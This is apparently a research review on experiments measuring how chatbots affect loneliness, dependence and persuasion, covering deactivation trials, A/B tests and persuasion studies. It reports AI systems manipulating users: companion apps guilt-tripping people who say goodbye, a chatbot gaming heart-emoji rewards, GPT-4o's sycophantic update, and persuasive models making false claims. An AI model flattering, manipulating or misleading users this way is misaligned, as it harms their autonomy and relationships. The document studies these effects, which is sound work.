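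Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect them. They may be right, but each conversation in their study lasted only three turns, and participants knew nothing about the possible effects on their friendships. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank by more than half over a month, so people can like a style more at first than they will later. A better test of user choice would let people switch between versions for several weeks and tell half of them what the fourth study found.

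Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies or brief chats have the same problem, because warmth and agreement appeal to people most in short exchanges.

### What a designer could do with these results

None of the three trials tested quite the change a company is likely to make. The choice of comparison matters for sycophancy too, as Ben Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot was more neutral than most products. GPT-4o tends to agree with people by default, so the researchers ran each reply through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation. A company that made its usual chatbot slightly less agreeable should expect an effect smaller than 0.20.

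The main comparison by Kirk and colleagues is also between versions that are far apart, with an average λ of 0.75 for the warm ones and −0.75 for the cold ones. A company whose chatbot is at about 0.3 might consider going down to 0. For that decision, the dose-response curve is more useful than the 6-point difference from the main comparison, though it is less precise because only about 400 people received each dose.

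The results of two of the trials seem to conflict on how conversation topics affect dependence, but their comparison groups differed. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points out of 100. Their comparison group discussed government policy, which hardly anyone wants to consult a chatbot about between sessions. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics were, if anything, associated with slightly less dependence, but their comparison group could talk about anything, including their feelings. Neither result gives a company much reason to steer users away from personal subjects.

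The trials also disagree about whether people come to feel more understood, and this is harder to explain. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with warmer chatbots. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood over three weeks, and the increase was faster with the sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim's trial used a different model, and everyone in it discussed personal dilemmas, whereas half of the people in Kirk's discussed policy. Until someone repeats the measurement with the same questions and topics, companies shouldn't assume that users' sense of being understood will fade.

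So far, the trials give designers the least reason to worry about voice, at least for people who use it for a few minutes a day. The case against warmth depends on how seriously one takes separation distress. Warm chatbots made people somewhat sadder to leave, but there was no sign over four weeks that this harmed their health or friendships. The case against sycophancy is a little stronger because sycophancy appears to harm people's relationships outside the chat, and because people in the single-conversation study did not find a chatbot more informative when it agreed with them. That case still rests mainly on one exploratory measure in one three-week trial.

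Researchers could also separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy, since a company may want to keep one and drop the other. They could test four versions of a chatbot: warm and agreeable, warm and impartial, cold and agreeable, and cold and impartial. If the warm, impartial version left people as satisfied with their friends as the cold, impartial one, companies could make a chatbot warm without making it sycophantic. A fifth group with no chatbot, asked the same questions every week, would show whether any of the four versions was better than having no chatbot.

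## Field trials: withdrawing AI and testing changes on live services

The trials so far gave people chatbots they had not chosen. To study products people already use, researchers can pay users to stop for a while, or a company can randomly assign users to different versions.

### Paying people to stop

Deactivation trials come from research on social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off it for just the first week.

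The controls' short break, like the one-day break in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, was meant to limit demand effects and uneven dropout.

People who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People who left Instagram improved by 0.041 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after correction for the study's many other outcomes.

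The researchers also tracked some participants' phones. People who stopped using Instagram spent all the time they saved in other apps, and those who stopped using Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. The Instagram trial therefore mostly compared Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. A trial that blocks one chatbot could easily end up comparing it with another chatbot.

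Allcott and colleagues used the same data to check non-randomised methods. They estimated the effects again by comparing different users and by following the same users over time, as survey researchers do. Both methods gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues began a similar trial with AI. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific for people who had used it at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and would give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 took part. They randomly assigned 306 participants to go without AI for 14 days and 319 to go without it for one day.

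A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Participants answered five surveys, the first before the break, and eleven short daily questionnaires. Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered a follow-up survey.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
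| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | 0.13 | No |

The abstract states that deactivation significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average difference over the two weeks was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The difference did grow significantly as the trial went on. Emotional state, general well-being and working time did not change detectably.

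The researchers think that ChatGPT replaces small exchanges between people. Someone without it may have to ask their mother for a recipe or a colleague for ideas, and these requests often turn into conversations. This explanation fits the survey evidence in *Living with AI Companions* on reduced human contact, but extends it to people who mostly use AI for work.

Participants' accounts only modestly support this explanation. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the two-week group described an improvement and another 42% reported little or no change. Only 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

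Heavier daily users did not benefit more (β = 0.002), even though they had more time to regain. People who had held their accounts for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. They may be right, but early adopters of ChatGPT probably differ from later ones in many other ways.

### Could dropouts explain the result?

The control group's break lasted only one day, yet a smaller share of them completed the last survey of the trial period (74.3%, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group). Bonuses may explain the gap, because the two-week group could earn $80 and the control group only $5.71.

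Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate how much a gap like this could change a study's result. He was studying how a job training programme affected wages, which was hard to measure because people without jobs have no wages to compare. The same method works when people don't answer a survey.

Assume that anyone who would have finished the trial in the one-day group would also have finished it in the two-week group. Then out of every 100 people assigned to two weeks, about 74 would have finished in either group, and about 12 finished only because they were in the two-week group. Those 12 have no counterparts among the controls who finished, so the comparison should leave them out. They make up

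(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 ≈ 13.5%

of the two-week group's finishers, or about 36 of 263 people.

Nobody knows which 36 people to remove from the two-week group, so researchers using Lee's method calculate the effect twice, once without the 36 loneliest people and once without the 36 least lonely. The true effect among people who would have finished whichever group they were in should lie between the two results.

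If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.5% of people from one end shifts the average by about 0.25 standard deviations. A measured effect of −0.10 could then reflect a true effect anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would narrow that range to about −0.25 to +0.05 if the first and last scores had a correlation of 0.8. The narrower range still includes zero, so in the worst case uneven dropout could explain the whole finding.

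But the worst case is unlikely. The true effect would be zero only if those 36 people had finished about 0.73 standard deviations less lonely than otherwise similar people. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results when they gave more weight to people who stayed but resembled those who left. This weighting corrects only for differences they had measured. Their main estimate includes earlier surveys, which some of the dropouts answered.

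Lee's assumption may not hold exactly either. Someone who needed ChatGPT for a work deadline might have dropped out of the two-week group but would have stayed in the one-day group. Dropout was a smaller problem in the social media trials because completion rates differed by only about two percentage points. Lee's range for the Facebook trial excluded zero.

### What the participants actually gave up

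Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% fully complied. Zhao and colleagues kept the rest in their main, intention-to-treat comparison because excluding them could have biased it. People with plenty of friends to talk to may find it easier to give up AI.

A common way to estimate the effect on people who complied is to divide the overall effect by the share who did:

−0.10 / 0.81 ≈ −0.12.

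This assumes that the rule-breakers got no benefit. But someone who sent ChatGPT a single message on the ninth day would count as a rule-breaker even after more than a week without AI, so −0.12 is probably too large. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring compliance as the share of days on which people stayed off the platform.

The estimated effect on loneliness is also imprecise. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than planned, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01. At this precision, an estimate must be about 0.09 in size to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 in size, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 1.8 times the true effect.

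Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, and people who have just made a sacrifice may want to believe it was worthwhile. At follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (β = −0.43), but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed only a small, non-significant difference (β = −0.11). This may reflect biased reporting, although the people who shared records may not be typical and the records cover only ChatGPT. Answers about loneliness could have been biased in the same way. One reason to doubt this is that reported mood did not improve. Someone keen to please the researchers, or simply happy about earning $80, would probably have reported feeling better in general.

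The trial also can't show how giving up AI would affect the people who value it most. Anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to take part was ineligible, which probably excluded both busy freelancers and people too attached to a companion to give it up. 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The result is a reason to worry about how ordinary assistants affect social life, but it isn't evidence about people who have formed a bond with a companion such as Replika.

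### What a trial with companion users would need

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users of a companion app to stop using it and then measured their loneliness or dependence. Such a trial would have to recruit people who already use chatbots, including ChatGPT, for company.

The researchers would need to decide whether to block only Replika or every chatbot. If they blocked only Replika, they would learn what happens when people lose it but can switch to another chatbot, which a regulator would want to know before restricting one app. Blocking every chatbot would show more about AI companionship in general. In both cases, they should record what participants do with the time they used to spend on the blocked apps.

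A two-week trial would be too short, because the final survey would mostly measure separation distress from losing the AI companion. Weekly surveys over at least three months would show whether people recovered and whether they ended up better or worse off than the control group.

Some people would find the loss very hard, so the trial would need more safeguards than one about productivity software:

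- Before assigning anyone, researchers should screen for suicidal thoughts and for people who rely on the chatbot in a crisis.
- A clinician should read the regular reports and be able to end someone's break.
- Participants should know the date on which they will get the companion back, and have time to say goodbye.
- The company should preserve the companion's memory and personality, so that people return to the same character.
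- Anyone should be able to go back early and still be paid for the surveys. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, people who logged back in lost only the payment for staying off.

The bonus for staying off should also be modest, because $500 could persuade a distressed person to hold out when they ought to stop.

Screening out the most attached people would leave a gap in the evidence about them. Researchers could test a milder change with them, such as cutting their use from two hours a day to one. A smaller change would probably have a smaller effect, so this trial would need more participants to detect it.

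### Tuning a companion app for return visits

Companies can run experiments without recruiting anyone. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of other users. Most users don't know they are in a test, so demand effects hardly arise, and they use the product as they normally would, which gives these tests excellent ecological validity. Their weakness is what companies choose to measure.

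Chai is an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023, its developers published a series of A/B tests (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). One model wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second model, trained on users' past behaviour, picked one. In one test, separate groups of new users chatted with bots that used one of three versions of the second model, or with a bot that had no second model.

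| The second model picked the reply most likely to | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Stop the user from asking for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would normally be active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%.

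The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Conversation length and return visits are both common measures of engagement, so a company could choose a different version depending on which measure it used. Length also depends on things other than the conversation's quality. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

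They did not measure whether users were lonelier, happier or more dependent after 30 days. They argue that a chatbot for casual conversation exists to entertain, and that people who enjoy it will talk for longer and come back. That is reasonable for enjoyment, but Owen would count as a success if he came back every night because he couldn't sleep without talking to the bot, and as a failure if he deleted the app because he had made friends.

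Companies can also raise engagement without making conversations better. *Playing Games with My Heart* found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, an audit found that five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as guilt appeals. In the audit, these tactics significantly increased engagement, so an A/B test judged on engagement would favour a version that used them.

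Larger companies run similar tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight new models tested increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Each test lasted seven days, which is long enough to show that people like a character but too short to show whether they become emotionally dependent on it.

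Another Meta team trained a chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the most strongly tuned version received 28% more hearts in a live test. When the team trained the chatbot too hard to earn hearts, it kept closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

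### When returning might be a good sign

The case for measuring return visits is stronger for some products, such as Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, because people can't benefit from support they abandon after a day. Ash's developers, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, also note in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) that users who engage more show larger improvements in depression. However, people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using it.

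Their own simulations show that the behaviours that bring users back can be very different from those that help them. The researchers used one model to play the users and another to predict who would come back. Rewarding Ash only for getting users to agree with it produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from rewarding a broad mix of behaviours. Rewarding it only for signs of therapeutic progress, such as users gaining an insight, hardly changed predicted return visits.

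With some of the versions tuned to please users, the simulated users appeared less distressed but also wrote shorter messages. Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less, so the apparent fall in distress was not evidence that they felt better. A company that monitored only the emotional content of its logs could make the same mistake and think users were happier when they were just confiding less.

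The developers then took a version trained on the broad mix and tested it for three weeks on real users, with about 6,700 in each group. More people came back to the new version. The developers did not test whether depression improved, because questionnaires burden users and dropout would have biased the answers. Those are real obstacles, but without that measure it is unclear whether the new version was better for people or only more appealing.

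### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had first tested the update on a small share of users. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), those users seemed to like it, and most of the automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI chose to trust the users rather than hold back the update because of these impressions alone.

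There is no sign that the random assignment was flawed. The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used ChatGPT, and a sycophantic model can do well on all of them. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, too, more than half of participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot after a short conversation with each version. Testing more people on the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

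OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Judging a model by user ratings is unlikely to reveal problems caused by training it on such ratings.

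OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying sycophancy and emotional reliance. The company has since promised to add one, and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes would have helped in April 2025, but testers can only flag what they notice, and a short session with a new model would not reveal dependence that takes months to develop.

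### Why rare harms need millions of users

Suppose OpenAI wants to test whether an update makes emotional attachment more common. It estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. If the update raised that share by a tenth, to 0.165%, another 75,000 people would show these signs each week, assuming 500 million weekly users.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, a company needs roughly

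n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

users in each group, where p is the usual rate. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, using the same two numbers as the earlier calculation for the word-game trial. Here p is 0.0015 and δ is 0.00015, so

n = 16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 1.07 million.

Larger changes are much easier to detect, because halving δ quadruples the number of users needed.

| Relative change from 0.15% | Users needed in each group |
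|---|---|
| 10% | 1,070,000 |
| 20% | 266,000 |
| 50% | 43,000 |

With 6,700 users in each group, as in the Ash test, only about ten people per group would normally show these signs. The rate would have to more than double before the company could reliably detect the increase.

These numbers also hold only if the company can identify attached users without error. The hypothetical classifier from the section on usage logs wrongly flags 1% of unattached users as attached. With that many false alarms, detecting the same 10% change would take about 10 million users in each group.

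No university could recruit that many people, but large companies can. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test on Pinterest with around 12 million users in each group, enough to detect a rise of about 0.1% in active users. If ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users, the simpler ChatGPT test would need less than half a percent of them.

Detecting a change in an average takes far fewer people. About 6,300 survey respondents per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in average loneliness. An academic team could do this with a company's help, if people in both groups answered the survey at similar rates.

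### Longer tests and outside researchers

Most A/B tests end within days or weeks, when the company releases the winning version to everyone. In a *long-term holdout*, the company keeps a small random group on the old version for months. If a new memory feature slowly made people dependent, the difference in dependence between the holdout group and other users would grow over time.

The company would have to survey everyone it originally assigned, including people who had deleted the app, because the new feature may affect who stays. It would also need a rule for ending the test early if one version proved harmful.

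Sometimes a company can't or shouldn't force a change on people. It can use an *encouragement design*, in which it randomly offers something and lets people decide whether to take it. Suppose a companion app offers half of its users a nightly time limit, 15% of them accept, and average loneliness in that half falls by 0.015 standard deviations compared with the other half. If the offer has no effect on those who decline it, the limit reduced loneliness among those who accepted by

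0.015 / 0.15 = 0.10.

Allcott and colleagues used their payments in much the same way, to estimate how staying off social media affected people who did so because they were paid.

The method has two drawbacks. The offer might affect people in other ways, for instance if it came with a suggestion to phone a friend. The test also needs many more users because most people ignore the offer. Detecting an average change of 0.015 takes about 70,000 people in each group, compared with nearly 1,600 if everyone accepted the limit.

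Companies have little reason to publish a test that makes their product look harmful, so it matters who controls the results. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, Meta deactivated the accounts and supplied usage data, but unpaid academics made the final decisions on the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. A similar agreement with a chatbot company could let outside researchers choose in advance which outcomes to measure, such as loneliness or failed attempts to cut down on use.

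Zhao and colleagues ran their study without that kind of access, using a browser extension they built themselves. An OpenAI grant helped pay their participants, but the company had no role in the design or the decision to publish. Researchers can block ChatGPT with an extension, but only OpenAI can give a million of its users a less sycophantic version and check how they are doing six months later.

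## Experiments on persuasion

A company can change what its chatbot tells a million users about politics, their savings or their marriages, just as it can change how the chatbot treats them. Researchers use persuasion experiments to study how much influence this gives the company. In most of these experiments, each person has one conversation with a chatbot they have never used before.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

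Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "The voting age should be 16", from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that argues for one side or to one that chats about something neutral. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings, usually adjusted for the first ratings. If the persuasive group averages 60 and the neutral group 51, the effect is 9 points.

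This does not mean that 9% of people changed their minds, and someone who moves from 20 to 29 is still opposed.

Participants usually give their second rating minutes after the conversation. This risks demand effects, where people give the answers they think the researchers want, and leaves participants no time to think of counterarguments. Some researchers therefore ask again weeks later to see how much of the effect remains.

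### Facts, including false ones

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people's views by nearly 12 points. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

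Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Telling them to do so produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the claims were often wrong. Under this instruction, only 62% of those made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up increased its false claims but not its effect.

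Giving the models information about the person added only 0.4 points. This result may not apply to companions, because the models in the experiment received at most a short profile and the person's reasons for their opinion, much less than a companion collects in a year of nightly chats.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. Dropout during the main experiments was low, at 2% to 4%, but slightly uneven between groups. The main results held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

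In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The effects were larger than those typical of video adverts, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

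AI can also be more persuasive than expert debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage came largely from writing more, at 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A companion that sends short, chatty messages would probably lose part of this advantage.

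### Signing a petition and giving money

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A seven-minute conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation behind the petition about 8p more of their bonus.

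The conversations that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had already supported it. An experiment that measured only changes of opinion would not detect a chatbot's power to get people to act on views they already hold.

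The researchers also report no correlation between the two effects, but this is weaker evidence. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found a correlation of 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and noise in each estimate would also push the correlation towards zero.

### Trying to measure manipulation

Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on public policy, investing and food supplements. One group read cards that argued for one side. Another talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier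 of two funds. A third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency.

On policy, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful, and both changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to sign a petition than the cards did. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less successful than others, but the model may have resorted to those appeals when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire.

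A company that counts manipulative phrases in its chatbot's logs will therefore get a poor estimate of the chatbot's influence. The count can still matter, because trying to manipulate someone is wrong even when it fails.

The model was most effective on investing and least effective on supplements. Part of this difference may come from the cards, which also contained one-sided arguments and were unusually persuasive about supplements. The model's effects would probably have been larger if measured against people who had seen no argument.

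The researchers list companionship, romance and mental health among the contexts they did not study. In all of these experiments, a chatbot with no past relationship to the user argued for about ten minutes on a topic that researchers had supplied. People may talk to a companion for an hour every night, and they choose the subject themselves.

### Eight weeks with a familiar chatbot

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler version. The researchers built an assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government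 to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. One reason is that people rarely gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people the assistant was meant to persuade never saw basic income mentioned.

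Timing explains part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but people may have seen the hidden arguments weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did, about 0.14 would remain after a month. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

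Participants were familiar with the assistant but hardly close to it. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. People who trusted it shifted their views more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and trust was not randomised. Participants had the open conversation with a separate chatbot inside the survey, so the trial can't show whether the familiar assistant would have been more persuasive than an unfamiliar one.

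The shortage of opportunities to persuade may also be specific to politics. Someone like Owen, who talks to the chatbot about his separation every night, gives it hundreds of chances to influence whether he calls his wife.

### When people try to leave

A companion app's attempts to influence a user are easy to observe when the user says goodbye, because the user has just said what they want to do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied these moments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps, exchange four messages each way and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37% of their replies to the goodbye, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did.

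The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they aren't limited to devoted users. But the audit used new accounts or fresh conversations, so it didn't test how the apps respond to someone who has been talking to the same character for a year.

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, the GPT-4 companion from the loneliness experiments. They then said goodbye, received a randomly chosen reply and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

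| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the person's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Asks if they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
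| Says it exists only for them and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The abstract reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. That is accurate enough, but it sounds dramatic because people who got the polite reply sent almost no further messages. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Of those who replied to one of the five tactics, 75% repeated that they were leaving, so some of the extra messages were just second goodbyes.

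The polite reply also closed the conversation, while the others left something unanswered. An ordinary question, such as whether the person wanted a summary of the chat, might also have kept people talking for a while. Adding such a reply to the experiment would separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, but curiosity seems to explain only a little of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. That reply added 82 seconds in the first experiment, and in the second the researchers attributed only six or seven seconds of extra time to curiosity. Anger made people write more but didn't keep them longer, which would make sense if they were scolding Jessie. Participants rated these feelings only after they had finished, so those who stayed may have concluded that they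 must have been curious. Still, in the second experiment, people who got the "one more thing" reply rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 51 after a neutral reply, while both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally.

User complaints would not necessarily reveal the most effective tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from a fictional company and read how its AI replied to a goodbye. Those who read a reply in which it grabbed or pleaded with the user were more inclined to stop using the app. Those who read the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to stop than those who read a neutral goodbye.

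### Advice about one's own life

Persuading someone to leave a job matters much more than persuading them to stay for another minute. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial of personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). After 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

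The share of people who follow advice doesn't by itself measure persuasion, because some may have done the same thing anyway. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor about a bad knee, for example, may already have been planning to book an appointment. To find out what the advice changed, researchers could randomly give people one of two sensible suggestions, such as phoning an estranged sister or writing to her, and ask three weeks later what they did. If 50% of those told to phone had phoned, compared with 20% of those told to write, the advice to phone would have raised phoning by 30 percentage points relative to the advice to write.

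A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues report that people who got sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it than those who got advice from a less agreeable model. This may be because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

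These results are about intentions, and people who say they won't apologise sometimes do later. But they suggest how a chatbot's influence could build up. If users trust a chatbot more and return more often because it agrees with them, it has more chances to affect their next decision, and they may be less critical of what it says.

*Tailored to you* followed people for longer, but only for five days. Its 992 participants had a daily conversation about relationships with a model that had access to their earlier chats, one that had a profile of them, or one that had neither. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it had information about them. However, everyone had all five conversations, so the trial could not show how their answers would have changed without them.

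### Which outcome to measure

| Outcome | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | Costs nothing to change, and much of the change fades |
| Stated intention | Willingness to repair a conflict | People may not do what they intend |
| Signature or money | A real petition, or part of a bonus | Low stakes, and the money often comes from the study |
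| Advice acted on | Phoning a sister | Usually self-reported, and people might have done it anyway |

A ranking of chatbots on one of these outcomes may not hold for another, as the petition experiments showed for opinions and signatures. Donation results also need a closer look, because in DeepMind's policy studies people gave up part of their bonus for a charity that the researchers had invented. In the study with debaters, however, AI raised real money for Save the Children and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

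The most relevant outcome for AI companions is whether users act on a companion's advice, because this is where its influence could do the most good or harm. It is also the slowest outcome to measure. A trial could use attitude ratings for precision and add one randomised suggestion to test whether the companion's influence extends to what people do.

### Does a bond add persuasive power?

People may be easier to persuade when they are fond of the persuader. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that making users more attached would strengthen tactics such as pleading with them not to go, because attached users have more to lose. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude logs fits this idea but shows only a correlation. Attachment might not make a chatbot more persuasive, because people who know it well have seen it make mistakes. They may also love a companion's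 jokes without trusting what it says about pensions.

De Freitas and colleagues' second experiment, with 1,160 people, comes closest to testing whether a bond with a chatbot makes it more persuasive. They randomised whether people chatted with Jessie for 5 or 15 minutes, and whether it replied to their goodbye with "one more thing". The tactic worked equally well after both chat lengths. By a rough calculation, the longer chat made it at most about a quarter stronger or weaker. But ten more minutes is too little time to form a friendship. The tactic also appeals to curiosity, which strangers can arouse, and the researchers suggest that guilt might depend more on a bond.

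No published trial appears to have randomised both a bond lasting weeks and an attempt at persuasion. Such a trial could give half of its participants a warm chatbot and half a neutral one for a month, perhaps using the steering method of Kirk and colleagues. Each half would then split at random again, with some people having a persuasive conversation and the rest a neutral one. With invented average ratings, the results might be:

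| | Neutral final conversation | Persuasive final conversation | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month with a warm chatbot | 52 | 64.5 | 12.5 |
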